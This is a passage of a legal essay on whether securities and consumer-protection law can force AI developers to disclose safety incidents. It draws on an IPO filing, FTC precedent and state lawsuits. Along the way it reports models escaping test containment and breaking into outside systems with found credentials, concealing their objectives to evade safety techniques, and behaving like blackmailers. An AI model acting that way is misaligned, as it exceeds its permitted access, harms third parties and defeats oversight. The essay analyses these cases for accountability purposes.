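Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company made public on October 26, shows how much safety information the general items can produce. Its risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as Meta had when it went public.

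Four Anthropic models got into outsiders' computer systems during security tests because a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* recounts one case, in which an early version of a model, given an impossible task, used a password it had found to become an administrator of someone else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private information. Anthropic said it had notified those affected and found no evidence that the models coordinated or tried to evade oversight.

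Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), drawing on Reuters, calls these incidents previously undisclosed. That looks like a mistake, since Anthropic had published an account of three such intrusions on July 30, and the filing is probably about the same ones. The filing did disclose that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month to better protect the model from theft. Anthropic explained that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Securities law most reliably brings out safety information of this kind, about safety decisions with a cost that investors can understand.

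Anthropic's general warnings to investors are unusually frank. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes the company as saying that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and that much of its evidence about the pace comes from "lagging indicators".

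An investor learns from this that Anthropic might not notice a dangerous jump in capability until after it has happened. An outside safety researcher would want the test results, which Regulation S-K doesn't require companies to disclose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The filing is blunter than those of other companies, but milder than what some of Anthropic's own leaders say elsewhere.

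The warnings also describe how harm to the public could harm the business. Some models have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, and Anthropic said this could bring public concern, regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. SpaceX's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualized images of women and children, and the company warned in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters that investigations into the images could make it lose access to some markets, according to CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*.

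The SEC does not check whether such warnings match what a developer's testers have found. Its staff can question gaps and inconsistencies in a draft, but the cover of Anthropic's filing, like that of any prospectus, states that the SEC has not ruled on whether the document is accurate or adequate.

Anthropic has an unusual duty because it is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Delaware law requires it to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted that purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, so its reports will have to address safety in some form. But the board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring them, so it can choose what to report.

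### Liability for what a registration statement leaves out

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought registered shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, omitted a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove scienter and generally don't have to show that they read the document. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully. The company can't use that defense, but it can try to prove that the buyer already knew the truth or that the share price fell for some other reason.

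If Item 105 required Anthropic to report an escape, it could be liable for omitting it even if it had said nothing about containment and nobody had meant to hide anything. This liability fills part of the gap that *Macquarie* left in Rule 10b-5. Not knowing about the escape would protect Anthropic only in some cases, chiefly under Item 303, which covers trends that management knows about.

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose the price falls to $70 after a hidden escape comes to light, and the buyers sue then. Someone who paid $83 could recover up to $13 a share. The limit is the same for someone who paid the opening market price of $111.50, because section 11 doesn't count anything paid above the offering price. If the owners of all 980 million shares recovered in full, Anthropic would owe about $12.7 billion, which gives it a strong reason to disclose anything doubtful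 in the prospectus.

Actual damages would probably be much smaller. The Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers must show that their shares came from the registration statement they are suing over. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so someone who bought on the market may be unable to show whether a given share came from the offering or from an employee. Buyers in the offering itself don't have this problem.

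Section 11 also requires a registration statement to be complete only when it takes effect, so an escape a week later would not make it defective. The company would face the same liability again only when it next sold registered shares, and a company that has just raised $81.3 billion may not need to do that for years.

### Whether the SEC could add an AI safety item

Strauss, O'Reilly, Rosenblat and Moure (2025), writing for the Social Science Research Council, proposed that the SEC add an item to Form 8-K requiring companies that already file with the agency to report AI incidents promptly. They examined more than 7,800 8-K filings and found that roughly two-thirds were positive.

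The finding fits the idea that companies use Form 8-K largely to publicize good news, which the form allows them to do voluntarily. It doesn't show that they are hiding bad news, since they may simply have had more good news to report. Testing that would require a list of known incidents and a count of how many led to a filing. The proposal still has practical advantages, since companies already know how to file the form, the SEC can penalize them if they don't, and anyone can read the filings for free. But it would have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI doesn't file.

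The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opposes this general approach. In a speech on AI on March 4, 2026, he argued that disclosure should depend on materiality rather than "disclosure checklists" and that not every new technology needs its own mandate, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. One advantage of his view is that a general standard covers new kinds of incidents as soon as they matter to investors. If the SEC had written a list of AI incidents in 2023, it would probably have missed agents that break out of their own tests. Anthropic's filing is also some evidence for him, since the company described its intrusions without a disclosure item specific to AI. But Anthropic had already published them and was about to sell shares under section 11. A developer in neither position would be under less pressure to disclose.

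The SEC probably has the power to add an AI item. The securities statutes let it require information that it considers necessary or appropriate "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. SEC* (1979), environmental groups had asked the agency to make companies publish much more about their effects on the environment and their hiring of women and minorities. The SEC held hearings and mostly refused. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, saying that Congress had given the agency broad discretion over whether to require information beyond what the statutes list. That discretion would help the SEC defend an AI item, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to force the agency to adopt one.

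The SEC has used this power for environmental matters. Item 103 requires companies to report environmental suits by a government if the penalty could reach $300,000, or a somewhat higher threshold that the company chooses. A $300,000 penalty would be too small to matter to investors in most large companies.

The SEC's climate disclosure rule is a less encouraging precedent. In March 2024 the SEC voted 3–2 to require companies to report material climate risks, and larger companies to report material greenhouse gas emissions. States and business groups sued, arguing among other things that Congress had never given a financial regulator such a role. The SEC suspended the rule within a month, and after the 2024 election the agency voted to stop defending the rule. In September 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defense. By then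 no court had decided whether the SEC had the power to issue it. The lawsuit's timing and a change of commissioners stopped the rule, and the same could happen to an AI rule.

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity item on Form 8-K covers only incidents material to the company's own investors. The more closely an AI item resembled it, the easier the AI item would be to defend in court, but the less it would tell the public. Congress can avoid this tradeoff by requiring disclosure whether or not the information matters to investors. It did so in 2010 for mine operators that file with the SEC, which must report certain safety orders on Form 8-K within four business days, including orders to withdraw miners from imminent danger.

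Materiality is a poor substitute for such an order because it depends on the size of the company. Suppose a model destroys $50 million worth of somebody else's data, and Anthropic pays for all of it. The payment would be about 0.3% of the company's $16.96 billion revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The same incident could be plainly material at a start-up. As the largest developers grow, they can do more damage to other people before investors have a financial reason to care, unless the incident frightens customers or regulators.

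### The listed company

In the listed-company example, American securities law imposes no general duty to announce the escape at once, even if it is material. Nasdaq, where both Alphabet and Anthropic list their shares, requires companies to promptly disclose material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares. But the exchange enforces that rule itself, and courts have generally not let investors sue over it.

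The company would have to file a Form 8-K within four business days if the escape was material and had jeopardized its own systems. Otherwise it could wait until its next periodic report, in which it must update its risk factors for material changes. For a large company whose financial year ends in December, the longest gap is between the third-quarter report, due around November 9, and the annual report, due around March 1. Such a company could therefore leave an escape on November 10 unreported for almost 16 weeks, or indefinitely if it judged the escape immaterial.

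The company would argue that a harmless escape by one of its models does not hurt its business. That argument would be harder for Anthropic to make than it was before its offering, because it has told investors that alarming behavior by its models could damage its reputation even if nobody is harmed, and that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt its business. A regulator could cite both statements.

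Anthropic's public promises now also reach people trading its shares. After the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems "will remain under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A promise about future conduct is hard to prove false. But if Anthropic repeated it without disclosing that one of its systems had escaped, investors could base a half-truth claim on that statement.

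## Deception and unfairness in consumer protection law

The FTC Act protects consumers rather than investors, so it applies to an AI developer whether or not the company has sold shares. Section 5 forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress chose general words because it expected any list of bad practices to go out of date. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce.

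### The two tests

In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC explained that to prove deception it must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product.

Deception is much easier to prove than securities fraud. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company was reckless or meant to mislead anyone, or that any consumer believed the claim or lost anything by it. It presumes that express claims are material, since a company would be unlikely to make a claim that influenced nobody. It also presumes that implied claims are material if they concern a product's safety, cost or fitness for its purpose.

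A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC adopted this test in 1980, and Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994, extending it to practices that are "likely to cause" such an injury. Intent is irrelevant, as it is in deception cases. But the FTC has to weigh the injury against the benefits, a step it skips in deception cases because it sees no benefit in misleading people.

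An unfairness case doesn't need a misleading statement. It might therefore work against a company that knew of a danger and said nothing.

### International Harvester

The leading decision on that situation is the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984). From 1939 the company made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors with the fuel tank just above and behind the engine, where the fuel got very hot. If the driver loosened the cap while the engine was hot, gasoline could shoot up to 20 feet into the air, soak the driver and catch fire. The FTC knew of one person killed and eleven burned this way.

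The company began receiving reports of "fuel geysering" in 1955, and its engineers soon found that gasoline in the tanks was reaching boiling point. In 1958 it described the problem in a bulletin to its dealers, who generally didn't pass such bulletins on. From 1963 the manuals for new tractors told drivers not to open a hot tank, but not why. The company added a warning decal in 1976, when it had almost stopped making gasoline tractors. In August 1980 it wrote to about 630,000 customers, explained the hazard and offered them a free new cap. The campaign cost about $2.8 million, or $4.40 per customer.

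The FTC filed its complaint that October. An administrative law judge found in 1982 that the company's failure to warn had been both deceptive and unfair. On appeal, the commissioners upheld only the unfairness finding.

The FTC's commissioners reasoned that a seller's silence can deceive when it leaves a half-truth standing or when the circumstances imply a claim. Selling a car implies that it can go at least 55 miles an hour, and selling any product implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose and free of gross safety hazards. Any other silence is a pure omission, which the commissioners refused to treat as deceptive. Consumers may have mistaken beliefs about practically anything, including the sodium in canned beans and the canner's policy on trade with Chile, and a seller can't correct them all. Silence also usually isn't a deliberate choice in the way a claim is, so the FTC can't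 presume that requiring a company to disclose more would do more good than harm.

The commissioners then asked whether selling the tractors had implied anything false. They knew of twelve injuries among 1.3 million tractors in more than 40 years, a rate below 0.001%. At that rate the tractors were reasonably fit for use, so the company's silence hadn't deceived anyone.

But the failure to warn people was unfair. The injuries were few but severe, and warnings would have cost little by comparison. The company argued that farmers could have avoided injury by leaving the cap on, as its manuals advised. The commissioners replied that people cannot reasonably avoid a danger if they know the rule but not what happens when they break it. One farmer testified that he loosened the cap several times a day to stop a hissing noise.

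The commissioners found a violation but issued no order. The company had already sent its warning, and the industry had moved to diesel. The company had begun planning the warning campaign in 1979, before the FTC started investigating. Paul Rand Dixon, a commissioner who had voted against bringing the case, thought the FTC's staff might deserve credit for one improvement to the letters. They mentioned specific geysering accidents, and he found no sign that the company had originally planned to include these.

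The FTC has not always been consistent about when silence is deceptive rather than unfair. Two years before the *Harvester* decision, the FTC (1982) charged the companies behind the Jeep CJ with deception because they had not told buyers that sharp turns on pavement could make the driver lose control. In October 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned 24 healthcare companies that failing to disclose the price of a scheduled service may be deceptive, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*. A company therefore takes some risk if it relies on its silence as a defense.

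### Whether a developer would have to warn

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that works on customers' computers. The developer's own tests have shown that the agent occasionally gets around the limits on which files and networks it may use. The developer has said nothing on the subject.

Under *Harvester* this silence probably isn't deceptive, as long as the agent usually works. The commissioners judged fitness by the rate of accidents, so a widely used product can injure many people and still count as reasonably fit. At Harvester's rate, a chatbot with a billion users could seriously injure about 9,000 of them.

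The unfairness test first requires a substantial injury. Deleted files or stolen passwords cost people money, the usual injury in FTC cases. The 1980 policy also covers unwarranted health and safety risks, but excludes "trivial or merely speculative" harm. In *Harvester*, the commissioners had 40 years of accident data. A developer whose tests point to a rare but catastrophic failure has no such record, and would call the danger speculative. The FTC could answer that *Harvester* lets it rely on indirect evidence where there is no experience to go on, and that the developer's own tests are the best evidence available.

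Ferguson has read this part of the test narrowly. In 2024 he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that a general-purpose tool doesn't become unlawful because other people could misuse it. The FTC has since set the Rytr order aside, as DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. An agent that breaks its own limits differs from Rytr's tool because it can cause harm without a dishonest user.

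Next, the FTC has to weigh the injury against the downsides of a warning. Telling customers that an agent may ignore access limits, and that they should keep it away from sensitive data, would have almost no downside. Publishing the test results could have more, because an account of how the agent got out might help attackers, and a company that had to publish its worst results might run fewer tests. The FTC noted a similar problem in *Harvester*, where it said that a seller that has to disclose one fact may become less willing to volunteer others. The comparison therefore favors a short, specific warning but much less clearly favors releasing the evidence behind it.

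The injury must also be one that customers could not have avoided. Customers who don't know about a danger can't avoid it, and a general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably not change that. Like Harvester's 1963 manual, such a notice recommends caution without saying what might happen.

People who aren't customers can also be victims of an unfair practice. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled against a website that let its users create checks on bank accounts they didn't own. The account holders had never dealt with the site and could not protect themselves. If an escaped AI agent damages strangers' systems, those strangers are in much the same position. The FTC has often protected small businesses, but it is less certain to count a large firm like Hugging Face as a consumer.

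However, harm to strangers is a poor basis for a duty to warn. *Harvester* required disclosure so that people could make informed choices about buying and using a product. Strangers have no such choice to make, and they would benefit more from the developer containing its agents than from a warning. If an agent's escape is unfair to them, it is unfair because the containment was poor, so an order would most naturally require the developer to improve it.

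In the silent near miss, section 5 gives regulators little basis for requiring disclosure. The developer said nothing, so there is no deception unless selling the product implies something about containment. Unfairness is also hard to show, because nobody was hurt and, if the model was never released, no customer is running it. But if the escape reveals a flaw in a model the developer already sells, customers using that model on their own systems would face a hidden hazard, and *Harvester* would support a duty to tell them about it.

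### Public pledges and the White House Accord

In the contradicted assurance example, the developer told customers that its models were securely contained. The FTC would have a stronger case than an investor because it would presume an express claim like this to be material, and the executives' ignorance of the escape would be no defense. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A developer that made this claim without ever testing its containment would have trouble meeting that requirement even if no model had escaped.

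The developer might argue that customers choose a chatbot for its answers and don't care how the company runs its laboratory. The FTC's AI cases so far have concerned what products can do, such as how well a scanner detects weapons. But a business that gives an agent access to its confidential records may care a great deal about containment.

The FTC can also act on a promise that a company sincerely meant to keep. In 2002 it settled with the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders about taking Prozac. The FTC alleged that the company's privacy promises were deceptive because it hadn't taken appropriate steps to keep them. As in securities law, a developer can avoid liability for future statements if it stops making the promise.

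The most prominent recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. It has four layers: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

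Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, thinks the Accord may be enforceable. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an essay in Homeland Security News Wire, takes the contrary view. It was written by a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies, and it objects to the Accord's wording. The signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and no evidence could show such a statement to be false. They used "will" only about meeting regularly to set standards.

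That objection doesn't account for another statement by the signers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes them calling the controls and audits critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies" and adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that did not intend to hire an auditor would have been making a false statement. It is no defense that the pledge was voluntary, because deception law mostly concerns claims that nobody had to make.

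The bigger problem is that the Accord sets no standard for what counts as a robust control or an adequate audit. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord leaves the companies to define their own oversight. A company could therefore do very little and still claim to have kept its word.

The White House has since made the pledge easier to check. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. In January, anyone will be able to ask a company whether it has an auditor. If it falsely says yes, that is an ordinary deception case. If it misses the deadline, the FTC would have to argue that a broken promise is deceptive,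 and companies have more often settled such claims than fought them.

The FTC may not want to bring such a case. Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force carrying out the Accord, and the president has praised the Accord as self-policing. State attorneys general could make the same argument under their own laws without the FTC's approval.

Even with strict enforcement, the public would learn little about dangerous capabilities or incidents, because the auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board. None of the four layers includes a report to a regulator or the public.

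### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI over its assurances about ChatGPT. Each of the eight attorneys general sued in a court of their own state (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*), though news reports often describe a single lawsuit.

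Eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety and of designing it to encourage emotional dependence, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. Arkansas wants a court to restrict OpenAI's advanced testing and its work on models that improve themselves until the company adds safeguards. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states also cite AI cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving protections such as parental controls.

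Texas has brought a similar suit, and Florida sued first, on June 1. Florida's claim comes closest to addressing withheld safety information. The state accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" while it sold ChatGPT to the public, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. To prove that, Florida will have to obtain the warnings, some of which may become public at trial.

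California's suit, filed on November 16, is a real example of the outside harm case, combined with a contradicted assurance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion that its agents had already got out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. That claim doesn't fit the company's August report, in which its own alert flagged odd activity on July 19.

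California brings two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither requires the victims to be OpenAI's customers. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, an argument that resembles the balancing in the FTC's unfairness test. No court has ruled on these claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

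The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted only the roughly 80 times that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents in testing, the two named defendants would together owe at most about $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person misled, as California courts have sometimes done.

The figure of 80 is new information that OpenAI gave to Bonta's office during his investigation. The company reported these cases itself, and they may not all have involved break-ins. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If so, they were getting into other people's systems before July 9, the date OpenAI has given for the first break-in on an outside platform.

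The investigation shows that a state can use subpoenas to obtain facts a company has not published, but that the process can be slow. Four months after the intrusion, Bonta complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

### The FTC's proposed statement on steered outputs

The FTC has meanwhile tried to use deception law to expose a different kind of hidden information, the objectives toward which companies steer their AI models. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. As DiResta summarizes the argument, companies have marketed their systems as producing the best output they can, so consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate output. A company that steers its model toward some other objective without saying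 so may therefore be deceiving them. It could avoid liability by disclosing the objective prominently enough. The FTC also warned companies against altering outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the FTC's proposed policy in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They mainly argue that it violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, partly by compelling companies to speak. They also argue that the FTC's theory of deception fails because the agency cited no survey or complaint data about what consumers expect, and its footnotes quote companies making different promises. xAI calls its chatbot Grok "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude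 as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A company normally cures a false claim by no longer making it, but the groups say the proposal would require it to rebuild its product to match the FTC's interpretation of the claim or publish a disclaimer.

An FTC policy statement has no legal force. The FTC can use one to tell companies how it reads section 5, but the statement can't create a duty or override a state law, and a court would decide for itself what the section means.

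The groups don't oppose transparency. They think Congress or a regulator might lawfully require standardized "model cards" with technical facts about each model, and they suggest using test results to check safety claims that developers already make.

The FTC apparently has not adopted a final version of the proposal. It matters for safety information because it relies on an implied claim, as the commissioners did in *Harvester* for products that aren't fit for use. If selling a chatbot implies that nobody has secretly steered it, a later FTC might say that selling an agent implies that its developer can control it. A developer that kept quiet about 80 escapes would then be deceiving its customers, so undisclosed near misses could lead to deception cases. The groups' objection about evidence would apply here too, since the FTC would need to show that customers expect developers to be in control.

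### What the FTC can order

When the FTC wins or settles a case, it usually gets an order that tells one company what to stop doing and sometimes what to do. These orders often last 20 years, and a company that breaks one can owe large civil penalties. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. The new order required the company to report to the FTC, within 30 days, any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. A similar order could make an AI developer report every time an agent escapes, but the FTC would first have to win or settle a case against that developer.

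The order would also have to be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data-security program, because no court could tell when the laboratory had broken it. An order to "report dangerous behavior" might fail for the same reason, but an order to "report within ten days any case in which an agent reaches the internet without permission" would probably be clear enough.

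A first violation of section 5 generally carries no civil penalty. For decades the FTC instead used section 13(b) of the Act, which allows injunctions, to ask federal courts to make companies return the money they had taken. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender ordered to pay about $1.3 billion. The justices held unanimously that the power to issue an injunction does not include the power to order repayment.

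The FTC can still recover money if a company has broken one of its rules. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* describes two settlements from October 2026. A group of car dealers accused only of violating the FTC Act agreed to change its conduct, while a martial arts franchise and its sales agent, also accused of violating the FTC's Franchise Rule, agreed to pay $1.85 million. If no rule was broken, the FTC has to win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer can therefore violate section 5 regardless of its state of mind, but the FTC must prove something close to state of mind to recover money this way.

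State penalties partly make up for this. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). But a state suit also ends in an order against one company, and other developers can only guess how the reasoning applies to them.

If the FTC wins a contested case and issues a cease-and-desist order, it can seek penalties from anyone else who knowingly does the same thing. Settlements, which end most cases, don't have this effect. Neither does *Harvester*, because the commissioners issued no order. No AI developer has yet litigated such a case to the end, so no order establishes which hazards every developer must disclose. The FTC is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and any resulting order will bind only the company it names. To set one requirement for all developers, the FTC would have to write a rule.

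## Rules written to prevent fraud

Congress has let some agencies write preventive rules, which forbid or require conduct that isn't itself fraudulent in order to prevent fraud. The argument for using such a power on AI developers runs as follows:

1. Congress has authorized the agency to make rules that prevent fraud.
2. Developers who keep quiet about safety can deceive people more easily, and with less risk of getting caught.
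3. The agency may therefore require developers to disclose safety information.

If the argument holds, an agency could demand a report even of the silent near miss, which fraud law doesn't cover.

### The insider trading rule

The best authority for the argument is the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm that in 1988 was advising Grand Metropolitan, a British company, on a takeover bid for the food company Pillsbury. O'Hagan did no work on the bid, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options before it was announced and made more than $4.3 million.

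Prosecutors charged him partly under Rule 14e-3(a), which the SEC wrote in 1980. The rule forbids people to trade on secret information about a takeover bid if they should know that it came from an insider, unless they first make the information and its source public. Ordinary fraud law would also require proof that somebody broke a duty of confidence. The SEC left out that requirement, relying on section 14(e) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires it to "define, and prescribe means reasonably designed to prevent" fraud in takeover bids.

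An appeals court held that the SEC had in effect invented its own definition of fraud. The Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a preventive measure typically covers more than the conduct it is meant to stop. Someone who trades on a leaked bid has probably benefited from a breach of confidence, but often only the leaker and the trader know how the information passed between them. The SEC could therefore ban the trading without having to prove the breach.

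Fraud in safety claims is similarly hard to prove. If a developer tells customers that its agents are contained when it knows they are not, the evidence is in the developer's own logs. A duty to report escapes would expose the false claim without an inquiry into what any executive knew.

But the rule required O'Hagan only to "disclose or abstain from trading", so he could have obeyed it by staying silent and not trading. An AI rule on the same model would let a developer keep its escapes secret as long as it refrained from certain acts, such as selling shares or advertising its containment.

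Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on this part of the case. He agreed that the SEC may ban honest conduct to prevent fraud, but he thought it had to identify a real fraud connected with takeover bids and had failed to do so. Unequal access to information, he wrote, is not fraud. The majority thought the theft of a client's secrets was such a fraud. An agency that demanded test results only because the public ought to see them would have trouble under either opinion.

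### Who can be bound

The Court added in a footnote that the SEC's power under section 10(b) is narrower, because Rule 10b-5 may forbid only what the section itself forbids. Section 10(b), the most familiar antifraud provision, therefore cannot support a preventive rule, and most other antifraud provisions apply to people who trade shares or manage money.

| Provision | Whom a rule could bind | Preventive rules allowed? |
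|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b), Securities Exchange Act | Anyone who deceives others in connection with a securities trade | No |
| Section 14(e), Securities Exchange Act | People involved in takeover bids and other tender offers | Yes |
| Section 15(c)(2), Securities Exchange Act | Brokers and dealers who trade outside the exchanges | Yes |
| Section 206(4), Investment Advisers Act | Investment advisers, including managers of private funds | Yes |
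| Section 18, FTC Act | Most businesses | Yes, once the FTC has defined the unfair or deceptive practice |

Only section 18 would let an agency write a preventive rule for AI developers simply because they sell AI. Section 14(e) might apply when a private developer offers to buy back its employees' shares, but such a rule would inform the employees, who probably need the information least. Otherwise the SEC would have to reach developers indirectly, through the brokers and funds that deal in their shares. It has done something similar in the municipal bond market.

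### How the SEC reached cities through their underwriters

Congress exempted states, cities and other public bodies that sell bonds from nearly all of the federal securities statutes except the antifraud provisions. In 1975 it also passed the Tower Amendment, which barred the SEC from requiring them, "directly or indirectly", to file documents before a sale, according to the National Association of Bond Lawyers' brief *Tower Amendment*.

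The SEC instead regulated the underwriters, the firms that buy new bonds from the borrower and sell them to investors. It adopted Rule 15c2-12 in 1989 under section 15(c)(2), which closely matches the wording that the Court later read broadly in *O'Hagan*. Since the SEC amended the rule in 1994, an underwriter generally may not take part in an offering of $1 million or more until it has reasonably determined that the borrower has promised in writing to publish financial information every year and report certain events, such as a missed payment. A city that won't make the promise will have trouble finding an underwriter.

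The SEC's reasoning was much like the argument for an AI rule. In the 1994 release, it said that without regular information after the bonds were sold, investors lacked what they needed to make informed decisions and "thus, to protect themselves from fraud". It was particularly worried about individuals, who by 1993 held about 76% of municipal debt, directly or through funds, up from 44% ten years earlier.

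Several commenters on the proposal, including the National Association of Bond Lawyers, doubted that the SEC had the authority. The agency replied in a footnote that its authority was "ample", and nobody seems to have tested that in court. The association now cites the rule as one reason Congress doesn't need to repeal the Tower Amendment. The rule has lasted more than three decades and is probably the closest the SEC has come to creating a continuing duty to disclose under a power to prevent fraud.

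The SEC could try the same method with private AI shares by barring brokers from arranging a sale unless the developer had promised to publish notices of serious incidents. Section 15(c)(2) isn't limited to bonds, and the SEC already restricts brokers from publishing price quotations for a company's shares when current information about the company isn't public.

Such a rule would have much less influence on a developer than Rule 15c2-12 has on a city. Cities depend on underwriters, but a developer can sell billions of dollars in shares directly to a few funds and technology companies. The rule would mainly affect employees and early investors who wanted to resell their shares through a broker. A developer that refused to make the promise would inconvenience those holders but lose no money itself, though they might press it to agree.

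The SEC could also regulate the funds that buy directly from the developer by forbidding their managers to invest unless the developer promises to give notice of incidents. That rule would depend on section 206(4), which a federal appeals court has read very narrowly.

### The private funds ruling

In August 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to adopt new rules for the managers of private funds, such as hedge funds and venture capital funds. Managers would have had to send investors quarterly statements of fees and performance, have the funds audited, and tell all investors about special terms given to some. The SEC estimated the cost at $5.4 billion. Six industry groups sued, and in June 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down all the rules in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*.

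The SEC had relied partly on a provision that Congress added after the 2008 financial crisis, but the court held that it covers only ordinary retail customers. The SEC had also relied on section 206(4), which uses the same "define, and prescribe means reasonably designed to prevent" wording as section 14(e). Judge Kurt Engelhardt rejected that basis too, and much of his reasoning could apply to AI.

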